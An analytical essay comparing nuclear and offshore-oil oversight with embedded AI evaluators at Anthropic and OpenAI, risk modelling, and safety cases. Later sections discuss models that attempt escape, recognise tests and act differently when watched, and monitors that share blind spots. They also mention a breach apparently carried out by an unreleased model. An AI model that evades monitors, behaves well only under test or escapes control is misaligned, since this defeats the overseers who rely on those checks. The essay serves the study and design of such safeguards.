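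The commission bills the owner of each plant for the resident inspectors' time and recovers nearly all of its budget from industry fees. But a company cannot choose its inspectors, negotiate their terms or stop paying because it dislikes a report. To keep inspectors from growing too close to a plant, the commission bars them from owning shares in nuclear companies and normally limits their stay at a plant to seven years.

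Nobody has measured how many accidents resident inspectors prevent, because every plant has them and there are no plants without them for comparison. They do miss problems. Residents were working at Peach Bottom while its operators slept on duty, and at Davis-Besse while acid corroded the reactor lid. Having inspectors on site gives a regulator more information, but someone still has to interpret it, and the commission's review of Davis-Besse found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

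### Anthropic lets METR in

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company, are the nearest equivalent in AI to on-site inspectors. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access", and called on other developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models (pledge reproduced in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei cited the precedent of bank supervision, in which some government supervisors work inside the banks, but his wording is also very close to that of the nuclear rule.

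According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), Amodei promised the evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support within hours, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs. An outsider with access only to the model cannot check those procedures. The argument is sound, though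 Apollo would gain business if companies accepted it.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, asked developers to allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

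Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

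Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of a company risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level of access. The update also sets conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company under evaluation.

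Two METR reports published on 5 November show what deep access can reveal and how much a company may still hold back. They came from an earlier project that Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded programme. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration probably came from AI itself.

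METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a real difficulty that reactor inspectors rarely face, since a report on a leaking valve does not help anyone build a more dangerous reactor. But the company under review still decided what to withhold, whereas at a nuclear plant the regulator decides.

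In the second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Evaluators invited by a company can evidently contradict it in public, though this is one case, and the disagreement did not force Anthropic to stop anything.

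### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI moved more slowly, publishing its principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding about, say, the company's management.

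The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside the company, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.
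- **METR** will search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own checks may have missed in the company's largest run of training by reward. It also plans to test the systems that monitor its agents.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

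In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's role but thinks it looks much like contract work. The other three are closer to inspectors, but they work under much more restrictive terms than a resident inspector.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access to OpenAI as "scoped". The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say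 if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. However, Transluce can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring disputes to the committee. INPO's president used a similar route when he wrote to Philadelphia Electric's directors.

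The table compares the published terms of three of these arrangements with those of a resident inspector.

| | Resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The regulator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person |
| Access to staff and messages | Any worker, in private; plant logs, fault reports and meetings | Systems roughly as for risk assessment staff, who are free to talk | Authorised employees; no internal messaging | Pre-approved researchers; no internal messaging |
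| Control over publication | The regulator publishes and rules on trade secrets | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions; limits on using staff interviews | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to halt work | None personally, but the regulator can shut the plant | None | None | None |
| Duration | Permanent post; up to seven years per person | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |

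### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise as soon as the company announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A nuclear worker can speak to a resident inspector without the plant's owner knowing, and employees with something awkward to report are the most likely to need that privacy.

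Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in the autumn, wrote that the company was quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement described the programme as fulfilling the company's commitments at the White House and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

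OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking the relevant safety claims.

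The reply is only partly convincing. Transluce plans to document its conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR had set out what it needed a month earlier, so OpenAI had examples to work from. But starting with a pilot is sensible when outsiders will handle some of a company's most valuable secrets, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. Altman has not kept his promise, however, because the assessors, unlike employees, need permission to message OpenAI's staff.

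Gyges objects to the whole idea, including Anthropic's more generous version. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. His main argument is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

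He is right about the difference in authority. If a plant's owner ignores a resident inspector's alarming report, the regulator can shut the plant, whereas an embedded evaluator whose warning is ignored can only publish or leave. That doesn't make METR's work worthless. Even without that authority, an outsider who read OpenAI's incident records each morning, as a resident reads the control-room log, would have had a fair chance of asking about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Neither a six-week review of test quality nor an assessment limited to agreed claims is designed for such routine checking.

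### Laws and the White House Accord

So far, American developers have accepted evaluators mainly on their own initiative and under political pressure. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited this pledge when it announced its four assessors, so the accord seems to have had some effect. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could keep its pledge with anything from an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic to a short review on the company's own terms.

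Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers, which California's SB 53 does not. A legal requirement stops a company from ending the audits when it dislikes the results, but it does not by itself determine who chooses the auditor, and a company that picks its own may prefer a lenient one. In the nuclear industry, companies pay for inspections but the regulator chooses the inspectors, which avoids this problem.

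The European Union has the powers closest to a nuclear regulator's. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can make it restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But the office has no resident inspectors, and its authority is least certain over models used only inside a company, where most of the 2026 incidents began.

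### Loosening nuclear regulation to power AI

The United States is loosening its oversight of nuclear reactors, partly to supply AI data centres with electricity, while some governments are adding oversight of AI. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, including those on radiation doses. In the order, he criticised the commission for trying to protect people from remote risks without regard to the downsides. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason.

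Another order signed the same day as Executive Order 14300 directed the Department of Energy to help put reactors at its own sites, where they could power AI data centres. The department can authorise some of these reactors without a licence from the commission. Because the department also promotes nuclear power, this arrangement revives on a small scale the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974.

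The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that the US government is using the race to build AI as a reason to weaken nuclear safety standards and the regulator's independence. The timing supports part of this argument, but complaints about slow licensing are much older than the demand from data centres. In 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work faster. A deadline does not make a reactor less safe if the regulator has enough staff to meet it and remains free to refuse a licence.

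The commission defends its 40% cut in routine inspections by citing the industry's safety culture and a wish to concentrate on what affects safety most. American reactors do run far more reliably than they did when the commission started sending resident inspectors to them. But a policy of inspecting good performers less would have meant fewer inspections at Davis-Besse while its reactor lid was corroding.

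## Calculating risk and arguing that a system is safe

Nuclear regulators need to know which faults bring a reactor closest to disaster so that they can focus inspections on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often to expect an accident from the failure rates of parts and people. For example, it rates an inspector's finding green if the fault raises a plant's yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, and red if the increase is more than one in 10,000. After Piper Alpha, British offshore regulators instead required each operator to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have started to borrow both methods.

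### Event trees and fault trees

Until the 1970s, engineers judged a reactor by whether it could survive a fixed set of accidents, such as the rupture of its largest pipe. They seldom asked how likely each accident was. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate those odds for American reactors. The final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex system.

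An event tree starts with something going wrong, the initiating event, and follows what happens next. If a plant loses outside power, the diesel generators either start or fail. If they fail, a steam-driven pump either works or doesn't. Each path through the tree ends in a safe shutdown or a damaged core, and its frequency is:

frequency of the initiating event × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails, given that safeguard 1 has failed × ...

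A fault tree supplies the probabilities for those branches by working backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a cooling pump delivers no water if its motor fails to start (3 times in 1,000), its power supply fails (2 in 1,000) or somebody has left a valve closed (1 in 1,000). Any one of these faults is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets about 6 in 1,000. If the plant has two such pumps and needs only one, cooling is lost only when both fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.006 by 0.006 and gets 36 in a million.

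That multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If both run on the same power supply, losing it disables both, and the true figure is at least 2 in 1,000, more than 50 times worse. Analysts can see this problem in a careful fault tree because the same power supply appears under both pumps. They therefore search the tree for the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, and worry most about any single failure that would cause it alone.

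### When safeguards fail together

Some common causes, such as a manufacturing fault or a technician who makes the same mistake on both pumps, are harder to see than a shared power supply. Analysts usually allow for these by assuming that a certain fraction of failures affects every similar safeguard at once.

Take an event that occurs 0.1 times a year and two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01. If the safeguards are independent, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared. The shared failures have a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for the failures particular to each safeguard:

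chance that both fail = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

accident rate = 0.1 × 0.00108 ≈ 0.00011 a year

The rate is now about eleven times higher, and more than 90% of it comes from the shared cause. We can use the same method to calculate the effect of two possible improvements.

| Arrangement | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent safeguards | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
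| Two safeguards, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00011 | About 9,300 years |
| Three safeguards, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.00010 | About 10,000 years |
| Two safeguards, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.00002 | About 50,000 years |

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while making the existing two more different from each other removes about four fifths of it.

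A real example occurred while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The systems had backups, but the cables ran so close together that one fire could damage them all. The operators kept the core under water by using pumps that were not intended for that purpose.

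### Predictions and the record

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years. It also found that small leaks, equipment breakdowns and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later was of the kind the team had described. It began with an equipment breakdown, which led to a small leak, and human error made it serious.

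The report's summary was less careful and described the danger to the public from 100 reactors as about equal to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the summary.

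The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate there should have been about one core melt. Three accidents have destroyed or melted five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one accident in about 7,000 reactor-years, or one core in 4,000. In 2011, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, included partial melting and small and experimental power reactors in his count. He found 12 cases, or about one in 1,200 reactor-years.

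Defenders of the calculations object that Rasmussen studied two American reactors, and that nobody should apply his figure to a Soviet RBMK or a prototype from the 1950s. Estimates of the chance of a core melt at an American plant today mostly lie between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year, and American plants have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without one.

Neither side can prove much from so few accidents. If the true rate everywhere were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in that time would be about 8%. The lack of accidents in the United States since 1979 is even weaker evidence, because the chance of such a record would be 80% at that rate and 41% at a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years.

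The critics have a stronger case when they point to what the calculations leave out. One of the two reactors Rasmussen studied was at Peach Bottom, where operators later slept on duty, and pump failure rates don't account for that kind of behavior. Analysts can include an operator's likely mistakes in their calculations, but managers who ignore warnings are much harder to include.

Risk calculations are more useful for comparing options than for predicting accidents, because many of the errors affect both options equally. From 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of every American nuclear plant to use such calculations to look for weak points. The owners identified hundreds of improvements, which were worth having even if the estimates of total risk were wrong.

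### Cullen's safety cases

When Piper Alpha burned, Britain's Department of Energy both encouraged oil production and checked platforms against detailed safety rules. A company that complied with the rules could assume it had done enough. Lord Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It transferred offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no duty to promote oil, and in 1992 it introduced regulations that made safety cases compulsory. After a transition period ending in 1995, no platform could operate unless the executive had accepted its safety case.

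Safety cases were already in use before Cullen applied them to a whole industry that had been following a rule book. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces AI safety cases back to this older tradition in hazardous industries and dates Britain's first formal nuclear safety case to 1965.

An operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, which means until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. It also had to show that its management could keep the risks that low. Many of Piper Alpha's crew had died in an accommodation block that filled with smoke, so each platform now needed a temporary refuge where people could wait for rescue. The operator had to calculate how often an accident would make the refuge uninhabitable before people could leave,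 and show that this would happen no more than about once in 1,000 years. To support that figure, it needed evidence that the walls would withstand a fire for long enough, that the ventilation would shut out smoke and that people could reach the refuge from where they worked.

This shifted the burden of proof from inspectors to operators. Previously, an inspector who suspected danger had to find a broken rule, but now an operator cannot operate without convincing evidence of safety. Occidental's managers had assumed that their permit system worked because nobody complained about it, but in a safety case a lack of complaints would not count as evidence.

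Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, although helicopter crashes have since killed dozens of offshore workers. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found that from 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission recommended that the United States adopt something similar to safety cases.

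That comparison is weaker than it looks. Most of the deaths came from everyday accidents, which are a poor guide to process safety, and the European figures include countries with other regulatory systems. The North Sea well that nearly blew out in December 2009 was subject to the British regime. In 2012 a well at the Elgin platform leaked gas for about seven weeks, though nobody was hurt. When the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found many in poor condition, with overdue maintenance on equipment that their safety cases relied on. The reforms probably helped, but an accepted safety case did not guarantee that the platform matched it.

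### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared for the aircraft missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew. BAE handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.

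Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a critic of Perrow, argued in 2011 that the method behind safety cases is flawed, because a person who sets out to show that a system is safe looks for supporting evidence and discounts the rest. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm. She also found little evidence that safety cases produced better results than other kinds of regulation.

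Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage anyone from assuming the aircraft was safe. Other supporters of safety cases want authors to include the strongest objections and answer each one. Fixed rules also have gaps. At Macondo, for example, there was no rule for how the crew should interpret their pressure test.

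Leveson is right that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and the bias is most dangerous when the person judging the case also wants it to succeed. BAE and its customer both wanted to finish the Nimrod project, whereas the Health and Safety Executive had no comparable reason to want an offshore platform to open.

### Estimating AI risk without failure rates

The European Union, California and an international agreement reached in Seoul in 2024 all call on frontier developers to assess severe risks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that these policies largely leave the methods undefined. The European code of practice, for instance, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without explaining what that means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage compared with nuclear practice.

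Unlike a reactor, a language model has no list of parts with known failure rates. Jackson and colleagues note that its reasoning is opaque and that it can fail in ways that hide the error.

Anna Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version that does not use failure rates in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors work systematically through what a model can do, what it knows, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from those characteristics to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backwards from harms to the characteristics that would make them possible, as in a fault tree. They then place each risk in a broad band and write down their assumptions. This is a good way to find hazards that nobody had thought of. However, it does not produce a number comparable to one core melt in 20,000 years, and the bands still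 depend on the assessors' judgement.

Some researchers prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams that link events by conditional probabilities and let analysts revise those probabilities as test results and incident reports arrive. A network can show that the later stages of a cyberattack are possible only if the earlier ones succeed. Simpler models often ignore this kind of dependence, which is the "given that" in the event-tree formula. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, list among the method's problems the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts.

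Staged escapes could supply some of the missing rates. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A company that stages 300 escapes and catches them all can claim, at that confidence level, that it misses fewer than one in 100. To claim fewer than one in a million, it would need to stage three million and catch them all. Even that may be possible, because a company can run far more tests on software than an operator could run on a reactor. The result would apply only to the model and monitoring in use at the time, and only to escapes like those the company staged.

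### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and to release. Much of the early practical work came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its researchers helped write sample arguments for developers to adapt. The simplest, from 2024, is the inability argument, in which a developer shows that a model could not carry out a serious cyberattack even if it tried. The inability argument is becoming harder to use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's framework.

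A control argument assumes that the model is capable and might be hostile. Tomek Korbak and colleagues at the institute and Redwood Research worked on an example in which an AI agent operates inside a company and must not smuggle out secret data. A red team, whose job is to attack the company's own defences, builds a version of the agent that tries as hard as it can to steal the data, and the company counts how often its safeguards stop it. The case depends on showing that the red team's agent was at least as good at stealing as the real one could be, that the safeguards work as well in daily use as in the test, and that the company has estimated the real risk cautiously from the results.

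In a 2025 policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic committed to writing an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026. Its guidelines apply to training by reward and rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends penalising models that cheat, attacking its own test environments to find gaps, keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when monitoring raises a serious alarm. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

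It also tried to guard against the bias that worries Leveson. Staff are supposed to write down dissenting views and imagine how the run might fail, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full compliance would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, and he wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to veto a run. He also wanted the company to count an attempted escape as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. Nuclear regulators would agree with him on the last point, since an attempt stopped by the one remaining barrier is a near miss.

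By November OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use inside the company, and again before release. This requirement partly fills the gap between the September guidelines, which stopped at training, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet European and Californian rules and mainly covers released models.

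No regulator has to accept any of these arguments before OpenAI proceeds, which is the largest departure from Cullen's system. Even a conscientious head of safety works for the company that wants to train the model. On 1 December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability, but they have not said who would judge the proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. They proposed to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

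### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better because an engineer is testing it. In an *Atlantic* essay reported on by Japan Today, David Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may act differently in real use.

Suppose, for example, that a model would try to escape in one run in 1,000 when it thought nobody was watching, but never when it recognised a test. The developer runs 3,000 tests, sees no attempt and concludes from the 3/*n* rule that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only 300 of them measured anything, and the chance of seeing no attempt in those 300 was about 74%. The developer has therefore learned very little, and running more tests of the same kind would be expensive because only about one in ten would measure anything.

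Tests can also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and not proceeding above a set level. This is sensible, though a model that recognised tests without revealing it in its output would score well. Control arguments avoid much of this problem because they don't rely on the model's good behaviour in a test. Instead, the red team deliberately makes its agent misbehave, and the company measures how well its safeguards work against that agent. A developer can still overestimate its safeguards if the real model is better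 at evading them than the red team's agent.

### Robinson's layers

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He also wrote that each error was becoming more harmful as the models grew more capable. According to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he asked for "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wanted slow, careful planning and redundant safeguards like those at a nuclear plant. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he expected a major loss of control over AI to do far more harm than a single nuclear meltdown.

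OpenAI rejected his description. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. OpenAI has made such pauses. The company also believes in "iterative deployment", which means releasing models and improving the safeguards as problems appear. It cited the failures of its long-running model as evidence that limited use reveals problems that tests miss.

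Nuclear engineers do not expect perfection the first time either. They bring a new reactor to full power in steps and test it at each one, so gradual introduction is compatible with Robinson's demand for layers. But gradual introduction works only if a failure at an early step does little damage. Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a test at low power, where its design was least stable. Likewise, limiting an AI model to a few employees offers little protection if the model can reach the internet from inside the company.

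The redundancy Robinson calls for also protects less when the safeguards can fail for the same reason. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its monitoring already passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, and teams of its strongest models attack its containment to look for gaps. If these models have similar training, they may share blind spots. Suppose three of them each miss one escape in 100. A company that assumed their failures were independent would calculate that all three miss the same escape one time in a million. But if a tenth of each model's misses are shared by all three, the true figure is about one in 1,000.

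Several layers can also depend on the same condition. Monitors, automated investigators and some alignment tests all read a model's written reasoning. If a new model's reasoning is less informative, they all become less effective at the same time, even though a diagram would show them as separate safeguards.

The nuclear industry's remedy is to use safeguards that work in different ways. OpenAI now advises training frontier models without a live internet connection, a safeguard that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Records that nobody can alter have the same advantage. For monitoring, a company could combine models from different developers, simple rules and human reviewers, though models trained on much the same text may still be more alike than pumps from different manufacturers.

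Developers could measure the overlap by recording which staged escapes each monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 10 escapes out of 1,000, and their misses are independent, the chance that any escape gets past both is about 10%. If both miss the same five, adding the second monitor has halved the number of escapes that get through, whereas an independent one would have cut it by a factor of 100.

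## Where AI differs from reactors and oil rigs

AI monitors can fail together, as reactor pumps can, because joint failure depends on how safeguards combine, not on what they protect against. Lessons that depend on the physical nature of a reactor or a well apply less readily to AI.

### Few firms, high costs and public consent

Competing at the top of the AI, nuclear or oil industry is expensive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions. He thought one run might need 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, about as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. Few companies could afford this, so regulators would need to watch only five to ten.

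He also compared the supply of AI chips with the trade in nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civil and weapons uses. Each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers. A government could therefore deny chips to a developer that refused oversight. Stockpiling would not help the developer for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

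AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls this concentration temporary. Smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can do more with less computing power. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power. But lessons about preventing accidents can still apply if chips stop being a bottleneck, because peer review and shared liability are feasible as long as only a few companies run the most capable models.

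The energy industries also depend more directly on public consent than AI developers do. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the reaction to Three Mile Island kept American nuclear power from expanding for more than three decades. Offshore oil belongs to the public, so the government can attach conditions to every lease. AI developers can train a model without a licence, but they still need consent indirectly because they need sites and electricity for their data centres.

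### Hazards found after training

Nuclear engineers can calculate a reactor's decay heat before it is built. Belfield points out that AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Governments therefore use the amount of computation as a rough guide to danger, and 10²⁶ operations has become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Like the weight of a reactor's fuel, this figure leaves out the system's design, which can also affect how dangerous it is.

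MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) gives the personal view of a former ExxonMobil engineer. MIRI is a research institute that wants a halt to work on superhuman AI. The engineer says that industrial engineers have years or decades of failure data to work with, while AI companies rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

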